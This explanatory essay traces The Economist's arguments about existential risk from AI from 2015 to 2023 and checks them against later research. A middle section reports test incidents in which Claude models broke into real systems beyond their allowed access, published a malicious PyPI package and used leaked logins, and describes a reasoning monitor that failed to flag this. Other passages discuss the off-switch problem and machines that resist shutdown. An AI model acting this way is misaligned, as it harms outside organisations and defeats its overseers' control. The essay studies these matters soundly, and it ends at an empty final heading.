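# The Economist on existential risk from AI, from its May 2015 "Rise of the machines" issue to 2026

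## What The Economist published in May 2015

The Economist is a London weekly, founded in 1843, that covers politics, business and science. Almost all its articles are unsigned. Its issue of May 9th 2015 discussed existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the danger that intelligent machines could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The cover line was "Artificial intelligence: The promise and the peril". The magazine judged the danger remote and thought societies could prepare for it without giving up the technology's benefits. It returned to the subject in 2023, after the success of the chatbot ChatGPT, and again in 2025 and 2026.

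### A leader and a briefing

The Economist made its argument in two articles. "The dawn of artificial intelligence" was a leader, the British term for an unsigned editorial that states a publication's own opinion. "Rise of the machines" was a briefing, a long reported article that may reach a verdict but does not set the magazine's formal position. The briefing had the blunter subtitle, "Artificial intelligence scares people—excessively so", and readers commonly mistake it for the editorial line. Korbonits's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, dated May 12th 2015, did something similar, discussing only the briefing and declaring The Economist right. Chace's *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence* discussed the two pieces separately and found fault with both.

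The mix-up distorts comparisons across years, because a worried leader from a later year looks like a sharper reversal than it is when compared with the briefing's subtitle. The two pieces did run in the same issue, though, and the leader referred readers to the briefing for the technical background.

A change of editor cannot explain any change in The Economist's line on AI risk after May 2015. Zanny Minton Beddoes became editor-in-chief on February 2nd 2015, three months before the AI issue, and still held the post in 2023 and in September 2026, when *Economist video strategy* (Tobitt, 2026) described the weekly video programme she presents. In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose warnings had helped to prompt the 2015 issue, called her a "traitor to the West" days after she had interviewed him, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Zanny Minton Beddoes?* (2026).

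But the editor works out the paper's line with the staff. A former staff journalist who applied to be editor in 2015 described the Monday meeting in an essay on Scroll.in. As many people as can fit crowd into the editor's office and argue over what the paper should recommend, with the editor as "part coach and part referee". Anonymity makes the staff look single-minded, but The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?*, written under an earlier editor, called that impression wrong. New writers, or a shift in opinion among the staff, could therefore change the line under the same editor, and outsiders have no bylines to show whether this has happened.

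### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The issue responded to a series of public warnings from people whom nobody could dismiss as enemies of technology. In October 2014 Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that in building it "we're summoning the demon". That phrase spread more widely than the rest of the speech, but *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, also records a milder passage in which Musk leaned towards regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Lord Rees, a former head of the Royal Society, helped to found CSER, and Musk sat on its advisory board.

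In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that "full" AI could end the human race. He meant AI that can match or surpass people, which is close to what others call general AI, able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. He told the BBC, in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that people, limited by the pace of biological evolution, could not keep up. The BBC also quoted an optimist, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He thought people would stay in charge for a good while, but he still expected full AI within a few decades.

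In January 2015 Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, also voiced concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reproduces his answer. He expected that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. In an interview that spring Musk compared the problem to nuclear research, where it is easy to release energy but hard to contain it. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that he wanted far more effort to go into making AI safe than into advancing it. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who helped to develop the idea of existential risk, ranked advanced AI with asteroid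 strikes and all-out nuclear war.

The briefing contrasted these outsiders with the people building AI, who were "not, by and large, fretting" about it. That was fair to Andrew Ng, then head of an AI laboratory at the Chinese search company Baidu, who called fears of killer robots overblown, but less fair to the field as a whole. Korbonits pointed to an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, which Bostrom, Hawking and Musk had signed alongside leading researchers. Two of those researchers, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Chris Bishop of Microsoft, appear in the briefing. The shared signatures suggest that the two camps were closer than the briefing implied, though signing a call for research is not an admission of fear.

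The warnings carried more weight because technology companies were investing heavily in AI. Google had reportedly paid $400m in 2014 for DeepMind, a London start-up that Facebook also wanted. Facebook had hired LeCun from New York University to run its AI laboratory, and Baidu had hired Ng, who had once worked for Google. The briefing described this as an arms race.

### Deep learning as it stood in 2015

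Much of the briefing explained deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Chace, otherwise a critic, thought this part outstanding. The explanation began with an old puzzle, that tasks which are hard for people tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa. A programmer can write code to solve differential equations because people solve them by following explicit rules, but people don't recognise faces that way, so the programmer has no rules to turn into code. Machine learning gets round this by having the computer extract the rules itself, by statistically analysing many examples.

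Neural networks are one way to do it. They consist of simulated neurons, simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, which pass signals to one another. Researchers had the idea in the 1950s, but for decades computers could handle only dozens or hundreds of neurons, usually in a single layer. Chips designed for video-game graphics then made much larger networks practical, and researchers began to stack the neurons in layers. The briefing took a face as its example:

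1. The lowest layer receives the raw image and registers the brightness and colour of the pixels and how these vary across the picture.
2. The next layer combines those readings into edges and shadows.
3. The layer after that picks out combinations of edges and shadows that amount to eyes, lips or ears.
4. These features together make up a face.

The network learns these steps itself, without a programmer writing them, from thousands of images that people have labelled "face" or "not face". It searches at every level for features that the faces share, until its answers match the labels. The researchers then test whether it also labels new images correctly.

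The briefing's main example was DeepFace, a Facebook system of 2014 that could recognise specific faces "around 97% of the time", about as well as people can. The figure is right, but the task was narrower than the briefing's wording suggests. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, tested whether the system could tell if two photographs showed the same person, which guessing would get right half the time. DeepFace scored 97.35%, against 97.53% for people, and 91.4% on pairs of YouTube videos. Identifying the person is harder, and when the network had to choose among some 4,000 people whose photographs it had been trained on, it picked the wrong one almost 9% of the time.

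DeepFace depended on 4.4 million labelled photographs, and labels cost human effort. Hence the interest in the briefing in "unsupervised" learning, which does without them. Its example was a Google experiment in which a network looked at images from YouTube and came to pick out faces and cats, though nobody had told it what either was. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one frame from each of 10 million videos and trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines for three days. They then searched the network for the single neuron that best separated faces from everything else. It was right 81.7% of the time, where answering "no face" to every picture would have scored 64.8%. So the network did form something like a category of its own accord, but the researchers needed labelled test pictures to find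 it. (The briefing credited the latest networks with billions of neurons. It probably meant connections: Le and colleagues thought theirs, with one billion, among the largest then known.)

The third example was video games. The briefing mentioned a program that had learnt "Space Invaders", and the leader mentioned one that played "Frogger". This work goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which describes a network that learnt seven Atari games by trial and error from the pixels on the screen and beat a human expert at three. By 2015 a successor had passed human level on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), though it still struggled with games that required planning far ahead. The same design worked for every game, but it had to be trained separately on each, and a network trained on one game could not play another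 well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The leader described AI's abilities as "narrow and specific", which was accurate for the systems of the day.

### Surveillance and white-collar work

Both articles treated the nearer dangers as more pressing than a machine takeover. The leader put surveillance first. It said a state could use AI to monitor billions of conversations and pick any citizen out of a crowd by voice or face, and called this a grave threat to liberty in democracies as well as autocracies. Some of this technology was already in use. The briefing noted that Britain and other countries used face recognition at their borders, and that a report published that week had shown American spies using software to turn telephone calls into searchable text.

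The magazine did predict job losses, though neither the leader nor the briefing gave a date. The leader said AI would "turf out whole regiments of white-collar workers", but expected education and new kinds of work to absorb many of them after a painful interval. The briefing described software from Narrative Science, a Chicago firm, that wrote basic financial reports, and software from Kensho that answered traders' questions about share prices. It also described Microsoft's demonstration of spoken translation between English and German, which was cheap but well short of professional quality. Such translation would hurt interpreters but benefit everyone else. The briefing cited an estimate, from a 2013 Oxford Martin School paper, that up to half of American job categories were vulnerable, but conceded that the number of jobs at risk was very hard to forecast.

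Eleven years on, most office workers still have their jobs, but fewer new ones are being hired. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Neither pattern proves that AI is the cause. If it is, the 2015 articles were right about the kind of work affected but did not foresee that people at the start of their careers would be affected first.

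### Two verdicts

On the existential danger itself the two articles gave different advice, and four questions bring out where they part.

| | Briefing, "Rise of the machines" | Leader, "The dawn of artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| How near or likely is the danger? | An artificial brain is possible in principle; today's AI is no reason for alarm, "at least, not yet" | "Still a very long way off", and perhaps impossible |
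| How would the harm come about? | Machines become more intelligent than their creators and take over | Autonomous machines with superhuman abilities have interests that conflict with those of people |
| What should people do? | Ignore the takeover threat for now and look to their jobs | Plan ahead: open AI systems to scrutiny and fit an off-switch |
| How do the benefits weigh? | AI extends the mind, as paper and the abacus did, and gives everyone skills that few now have | The benefits are "huge", and the perils should not obscure them |

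The first row shows that the leader was more sceptical than the briefing about whether anyone could build such a machine, yet the leader told societies to prepare. The briefing closed by advising readers to "ignore the threat of computers taking over the world" and check that computers were not about to take their jobs. Gates had also put jobs first and superintelligence decades later, but he considered superintelligence a concern. The leader said that dismissing the fears as science fiction "seems like self-deception" and asked "how to worry wisely", a phrase The Economist reused as a headline in 2023.

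The briefing's advice and the leader's can be partly reconciled, because a government can do something useful about superintelligence even if one person, on an ordinary day, can't. But someone who read only the briefing's subtitle would have concluded that the worry itself was a mistake, which was not the leader's position.

The Economist's leader asked for little. It argued that planning for AI would be "easier than it seems", because people already live with powerful autonomous entities, such as armies, markets and bureaucracies, and know how to restrain them. It held that scrutiny and an off-switch would not slow progress, and it proposed no new institution or research budget. Musk had asked for far more earlier that spring, when he wanted more effort to go into safety than into AI itself.

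## The 2015 case against fear, premise by premise

The case made in the two May 2015 articles rests on five premises, though the articles never set it out in steps. A reader could accept some of the premises and reject others.

1. AI's abilities are narrow. Both articles relied on this.
2. The programs match patterns blindly and have no goals or awareness. This was chiefly the briefing's argument.
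3. Autonomous machines with superhuman abilities are "still a very long way off" and may never be possible. The claim is the leader's, though the briefing also stressed the gap between principle and practice.
4. Companies have little reason to build machines with interests of their own. Only the leader made this point.
5. Societies already govern powerful autonomous bodies, namely bureaucracies, markets and armies, so scrutiny and an off-switch will serve for AI too. This also comes from the leader alone.

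The claims about narrowness and pattern-matching were largely accurate descriptions of the software of 2015. The claims about distance and business were forecasts, and the comparison with bureaucracies was a fallback argument in case those forecasts turned out wrong.

### Narrow abilities

The Economist had good grounds for its phrase "narrow and specific", because a network that had learnt one Atari game in 2015 could not play the next. But its briefing also contained a hint that this narrowness might not last, because the method used to train such systems was general. Older programs had needed hand-written code for each kind of task, with one set of tweaks for images and another for speech, while the newer ones needed far less of it. Deep-learning programs had recently beaten physicists' own software at spotting particles in a contest at CERN, though the people who wrote them had no particular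 knowledge of physics.

By 2026 a single large language model, a deep-learning system trained on vast amounts of text, can do many kinds of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, record how long each takes, and calculate the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how hard tasks are, and that models usually finish them much faster than people do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment,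 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and reported that abilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

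METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones with clear criteria for success. Even on these tasks, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved roughly a third of those about that long and always failed another third. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

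Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. Naam estimated that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours by September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the in-house horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap is too large to ignore, but the exact ratios deserve some caution, because the in-house figures come from a stricter test that requires success 80% of the time, and Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores.

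The first premise, as The Economist meant it, still fails. Models in 2026 have surprising gaps in their abilities, but they are not confined to one task.

### Goals without awareness

As evidence of blind pattern-matching, the briefing said that people could fool image classifiers. Researchers had made pictures that looked like television static to a person but that a network confidently labelled as real objects. A network might also recognise a baseball by its stitching without any notion that a baseball is a physical thing. The briefing added that an image classifier had "no goals, no motivations" and was no more conscious than a spreadsheet.

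That passage conflates understanding, goals and consciousness. The trick pictures are evidence only about understanding, and a machine that misreads pictures is unreliable, which is hardly a reason to call it safe. In the sense that matters for safety, a system has a goal if it steers towards some result and tries another route when the first is blocked. A machine could do that with no inner experience. The briefing itself quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether computers can think to asking "whether submarines can swim". The answer to either question does not change how much harm the machine can do.

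Chace made a related objection. He complained that the magazine had concluded that nobody need worry about superintelligence because "today's computers have neither volition nor awareness", and he argued that this conclusion did not follow.

The Economist has a decent defence. The briefing said that AI would not be transformative for the reasons Musk gave, "at least, not yet", and its closing advice to ignore a takeover applied "for now". Read strictly, it made a claim about 2015, and no AI system of 2015 could have carried out a plan of any length. The leader also told societies to prepare anyway. But neither article named a sign that would show readers "for now" had ended. An obvious one would have been a machine that pursued a goal through many steps, against obstacles.

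Such machines now exist. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

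The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to get the address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and found none. It then found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

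Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention real harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that a firm with the same name as the fictional target must be part of the exercise.

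Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, although the models were pursuing the task they had been given and misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. It called the models' methods reckless and found a bias towards interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue. It found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it had already changed its mind once. In July it had thought the first three incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because it took the models' statements about a simulation at face value. It has since engaged METR to investigate independently.

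The incidents contradict the briefing's "no goals" claim, at least for the most capable systems. They don't support the idea that machines have ambitions of their own, and they aren't evidence for or against machine consciousness.

### "A very long way off"

The leader argued that superhuman machines were remote because psychologists, neurologists and philosophers were far from understanding how a mind might be made, or even what one is. The briefing said that decades of neuroscience had found no "vital spark" in the brain, which appears to be a machine of ordinary atoms obeying ordinary laws. It conceded that building an artificial brain, or a different machine that does the same sort of thing, must therefore be possible in principle, but added that actually doing so was another matter entirely.

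The two positions are compatible, but the leader's argument depends on the assumption that engineers must understand a mind before they can build something with its abilities, and the briefing undermines that assumption. Engineers didn't need to understand how people recognise faces to build a network that could do it. So the state of psychology in 2015 was poor evidence about when general AI would arrive.

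Forecasters have since tried to put a date on it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. The panel considered a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. On the assumption that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

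On those numbers, The Economist's position was defensible. When the leader appeared, 2050 was 35 years away, which some would call a very long way off. The panel was also estimating when general AI would arrive, whereas the leader meant machines that exceed people, which might come later still.

But the panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. The experts expected the longest horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from a METR investigation of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up the research that produces better AI. If that acceleration compounds, the post's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But Naam's in-house figures and the weak results on judgment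 are both reasons to expect slower progress, since research consists largely of deciding what to try next.

Informed people therefore disagree by decades. Nobody has refuted the leader's "may never be possible", though few of the institute's experts seem to think it likely. Its confident "very long way" is now harder to defend, because nobody in 2026 can responsibly rule out a much nearer date.

### The business case

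In its leader, The Economist doubted that anyone would pay for a general intelligence with "interests and autonomy". It said a car that drives itself better than its owner sounds useful, but "a car with its own ideas about where to go" does not.

The example is a good one, and customers still want to choose the destination. But the leader grouped autonomy with interests, and companies have turned out to want autonomy without the interests. They sell agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or code. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that many software developers now run several at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" with a filter that blocks dangerous autonomous actions. A company needs such a filter only if its customers let the agent work unattended. Investors also see a business in agents,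 and Newsroom America described Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation as a blockbuster.

The fourth premise is therefore right about machines with their own ends, but not about machines that choose their own means. A machine can do harm through its choice of means even if it has no ends of its own, as a car would if it drove across a playground to reach its owner's destination on time. The PyPI incident was of this kind. However, Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to mount a cyberattack, and its products have safeguards that the tests left out.

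### Bureaucracies, armies and the off-switch

If general AI did arrive, the leader expected societies to cope with it as they do with other entities of "superhuman capacities and unaligned interests". Armies have civilian oversight, markets have regulators, and bureaucracies must be accountable.

Chace called the claim that this made planning easier "outlandish". Afflictor's *AI Is Already Powerful Enough To Make A Dramatic Difference* more mildly doubted that the analogy was perfect. On the Scipol Velocity blog, *AI regulation* (2015) dismissed the leader as "silly" because it did not try to define what the regulation would look like or how anyone would enforce it. This complaint about missing detail is accurate, though a little harsh for a one-page editorial.

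The analogy is partly right. A ministry or an army can do what no individual can, and can pursue aims that nobody outside it shares. But people staff every such body. Soldiers can refuse an order, clerks can leak a file, and the institution moves only as fast as its people can meet and decide. Oversight works in large part because of these limits, and an AI system need not have any of them. Even with them, human institutions have sometimes escaped control, as when armies have staged coups.

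Scrutinising AI has also proved harder than the leader implied. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. When the company later tested a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, the monitor missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught it.

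The off-switch is harder to rely on than it looks, though it seems the simplest part of the proposal. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing had raised the idea of turning off the power. In a presentation called *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell listed the difficulties: shutting a system down can be expensive, it is hard to know when a shutdown is necessary, and the system may act to prevent one. A machine with a task could resist even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish the task once it is off.

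*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. In its model, a machine aims to do what is best for one person but is uncertain what that is. The machine can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to permit it or press the switch.

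Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person. If the machine acts at once, the average result is half of 10 minus half of 8, which is 1. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person judges correctly, only the good action goes ahead, so the average is half of 10, which is 5. Waiting beats acting at once by 4 because the person's decision carries information the machine lacks, so the machine keeps its off-switch.

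Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting gives 10, and waiting for a person who judges correctly also gives 10, so the machine gains nothing by deferring. If the person might err, deferring is worse, and the machine does better by disabling the switch. The same calculation applies to cases in between, if the person is equally prone to mistakes in both directions.

| What the machine expects | Average if it acts | Average if it defers to a perfect judge | How often the person must be right for deferring to pay |
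|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −8, equal chances | 1 | 5 | More than about 56% of the time |
| +10 with 90% chance, −8 with 10% | 8.2 | 9 | More than about 92% of the time |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 10 | Deferring never pays |

The more confident a machine is, the better a person's judgment has to be for the machine to have reason to defer to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think deference is always desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the child switch it off. Later papers also address human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) starts from the fact that a machine cannot always rely on the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what people want and takes into account that they make mistakes.

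Whether an off-switch works therefore depends on how the machine is designed. Engineers would have to build a machine that aims at people's good, stays unsure of what that is, and treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence about it. If the machine treats a shutdown as a random accident, it has no incentive to defer. The model does not specify how to build such a machine. It is also an idealisation, and nobody has shown that a language model weighs its options in this way.

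In the 2026 incidents, nobody stepped in to stop the models' attacks, even though individual runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had been unable to abort its task. That incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

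## How the argument changed from 2016 to 2023

### Two leaders before ChatGPT

In June 2016 The Economist worried about a machine takeover even less than it had the year before. Its leader *March of the machines* (2016), in the issue of June 25th, likened the debate to the "machinery question", the dispute two centuries earlier over whether steam power would make workers redundant. It gave existential danger one short paragraph, which called a general AI that could outwit its creators "a distant and uncertain prospect" and repeated Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before colonists had set foot there. The rest was about work. Cash machines, for example, had replaced some bank tellers but made branches cheaper to open, which created new jobs in sales and customer service. The Economist therefore recommended retraining and more flexible welfare,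 and left out the off-switch and the scrutiny it had proposed in 2015. The history of steam is a fair guide to how machines affect employment, but it can't show whether people would keep control of AI, because no steam engine could outwit its owner. The Economist told policymakers to "get going now" on jobs because governments had taken a century to respond to industrialisation, but it did not consider whether the larger danger might also need early preparation.

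By June 11th 2022, when it published the leader *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, The Economist had dropped the claim that AI was narrow. The leader was about foundation models, very large deep-learning systems that people can adapt to many uses. It called their intelligence "broad and adaptable", reported that their skills surprised even their makers, and added that "nobody knows where the limit lies". It still gave only a few sentences to the fear of malign machines, saying that foundation models were "light-years" from Hollywood's killer robots because a Terminator is focused and obsessive whereas these models are "fuzzy". That described the models of 2022, but engineers have since turned such models into agents that can be quite single-minded. The Economist thought it "more penetrating" to ask who would control the technology. Training Google's PaLM model cost more than $10m each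 time, so a few companies or governments might end up owning all the best systems.

### The leader of April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 100m people had used it within two months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). They warned that laboratories were racing to release "digital minds" that their makers did not understand and could not be sure of controlling. The Economist responded on April 22nd with a leader, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023), whose headline echoed that of its 2015 leader.

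The Economist began with the unexpected abilities of large language models, which could solve logic puzzles, write computer code and identify films from plot summaries written in emoji. It explained that these models needed no labelled examples and could in effect learn from the entire internet. It also accepted that the models' capabilities were growing faster than their creators' understanding of them. In 2015 it had treated ignorance of how minds work as a reason to think superhuman machines were remote, but it now saw ignorance of how the models worked as part of the danger.

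The Economist also changed its account of how AI might cause harm. In 2015 the leader had imagined machines whose interests conflicted with people's. The newspaper now mentioned an AI that makes poisons or viruses, or persuades people to commit terrorist acts, and said that such a system "need not have evil intent". A companion science article, *How generative models could go wrong*, explained why, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960 he had illustrated the problem, now called misalignment, with Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but cannot stop it, and it floods the room by doing exactly what he told it to do.

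The science article also discussed recursive self-improvement, through which an AI might come to outwit people. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, thought it plausible if AI could automate research. The economist Matt Clancy had argued that only full automation would suffice, because any part that people still had to do would slow the rest. If machines did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. The work left to people would therefore limit the acceleration, as Clancy argued, but a hundredfold increase would still be alarming.

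### What the researchers had said

To gauge the size of the risk, The Economist cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, an American research group. Of the machine-learning researchers who replied, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" (Grace, 2022). Another 25% put the chance at zero, and the median estimate was 5%.

The respondents were less settled than the median suggests. If about another 2% of them had raised their estimate to 10%, the median would have doubled. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, some very high answers raised the mean to 14%. Only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts approached replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

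The median researcher's estimate had also been 5% in 2016, the year of The Economist's joke about Mars, though the share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more had since risen from 3% to 9%. Because the typical researcher's view had not changed, ChatGPT seems a likelier reason that the magazine took the risk more seriously in 2023.

### Why The Economist rejected a pause

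The Economist said the worst scenarios "should not be dismissed" but involved "a huge amount of guesswork" and a leap from the technology of the day. This was true, but guesswork is as much a reason to distrust low estimates of the risk as high ones.

It argued more convincingly that people could deny a rogue AI the unlimited energy, money and computing power that many scenarios assume it would have. But a lack of money did not stop Claude Mythos 5 in the PyPI incident, and people can cut off a system only if they have noticed it misbehaving.

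The Economist was suspicious of Elon Musk, who had signed the letter while launching an AI start-up and so had "an interest in his rivals downing tools". Musk did release a chatbot, Grok, within months. But his motives have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea, and he was one of more than a thousand signatories.

The leader therefore concluded that heavy regulation or a pause "seems an over-reaction", and that a pause would also be unenforceable. It gave no argument for the second point, which is hard to reconcile with its own suggestion that governments might one day sign treaties on AI like those on nuclear weapons, since treaties need enforcement too. Perhaps inspectors could develop, over several years, ways of checking compliance that nobody had in April 2023, but The Economist did not argue this.

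### Disclosure now, treaties perhaps

The leader wanted regulation for "more mundane reasons than saving humanity", such as bias, privacy and intellectual property. It thought Britain's light-touch approach, which applied existing rules and created no new regulator, was unlikely to be enough. The European Union's draft law, with stricter duties for riskier uses, came closest to what it wanted, although it found the classification "overwrought". It set out its remedies in this order:

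1. Governments should at once compel companies to disclose how they train, operate and monitor their systems, and should require inspections, as they do in other industries.
2. They might later tighten the rules and set up a dedicated AI regulator, if the need arose.
3. They might sign treaties like those on nuclear weapons, "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk".
4. To watch for that risk, they could create a research body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which would also study AI safety and ethics.

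This went well beyond The Economist's position in 2015, when it proposed no new institution. The sequence is appealing because it does not commit governments to drastic measures on the strength of a guess. It is weakest on what should trigger treaties. The Economist did not describe what plausible evidence would look like, and the body that was supposed to find it came last and only as something governments "could" do. If the danger arrived through rapid self-improvement, the evidence might also come too late for diplomats to negotiate.

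Others favoured different models for an international body. The Economist's background article *AI needs regulation, but what kind, and how much?* (August 2024) reported that OpenAI wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Microsoft preferred a gentler model, the agency that sets rules for aviation. The EU supported a compromise modelled on the UN's climate-science panel. The choice matters because an atomic watchdog inspects other organisations' work, whereas CERN does its own research.

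### Do experts overstate the danger?

One of the leader's reasons for calm was that "experts tend to overstate the risks in their area, compared with other forecasters". The evidence was in the science article in the same issue. Ezra Karger of the Chicago Federal Reserve and the forecasting scholar Philip Tetlock had asked AI experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

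The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* returned to the study in July 2023. By then, prominent AI researchers had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The article distinguished extinction from a "catastrophe", which it defined as something that kills 10% of humanity, or around 800m people. Its figures, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, match those of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, so the 3.9% in April was presumably provisional.

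| Chance by 2100 that AI causes | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, as reported in April 2023 | 3.9% | 0.38% | About 10 |
| Extinction, as reported in July 2023 | 3% | 0.38% | About 8 |
| A catastrophe, as reported in July 2023 | 12% | 2.1% | About 6 |

The gap is large, but it shows only that the groups disagree. Concluding that the experts overstate the risk requires assuming that the superforecasters are nearer the truth. The science article gave two reasons to think so. People may choose to work on AI because they already think it important, and experts are less sensitive than forecasters to differences between small probabilities. The selection effect looks real, since 42% of the study's experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, against 9% of the superforecasters.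 But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with answers a few months or years away, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Karger said, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the figures could be too high or too low.

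Even the lower figure, a 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people, amounts to an expected loss of about 30m lives. That alone does not justify a pause, because the case also depends on how much of the risk a pause would remove, which The Economist did not estimate.

### How the forecasts turned out

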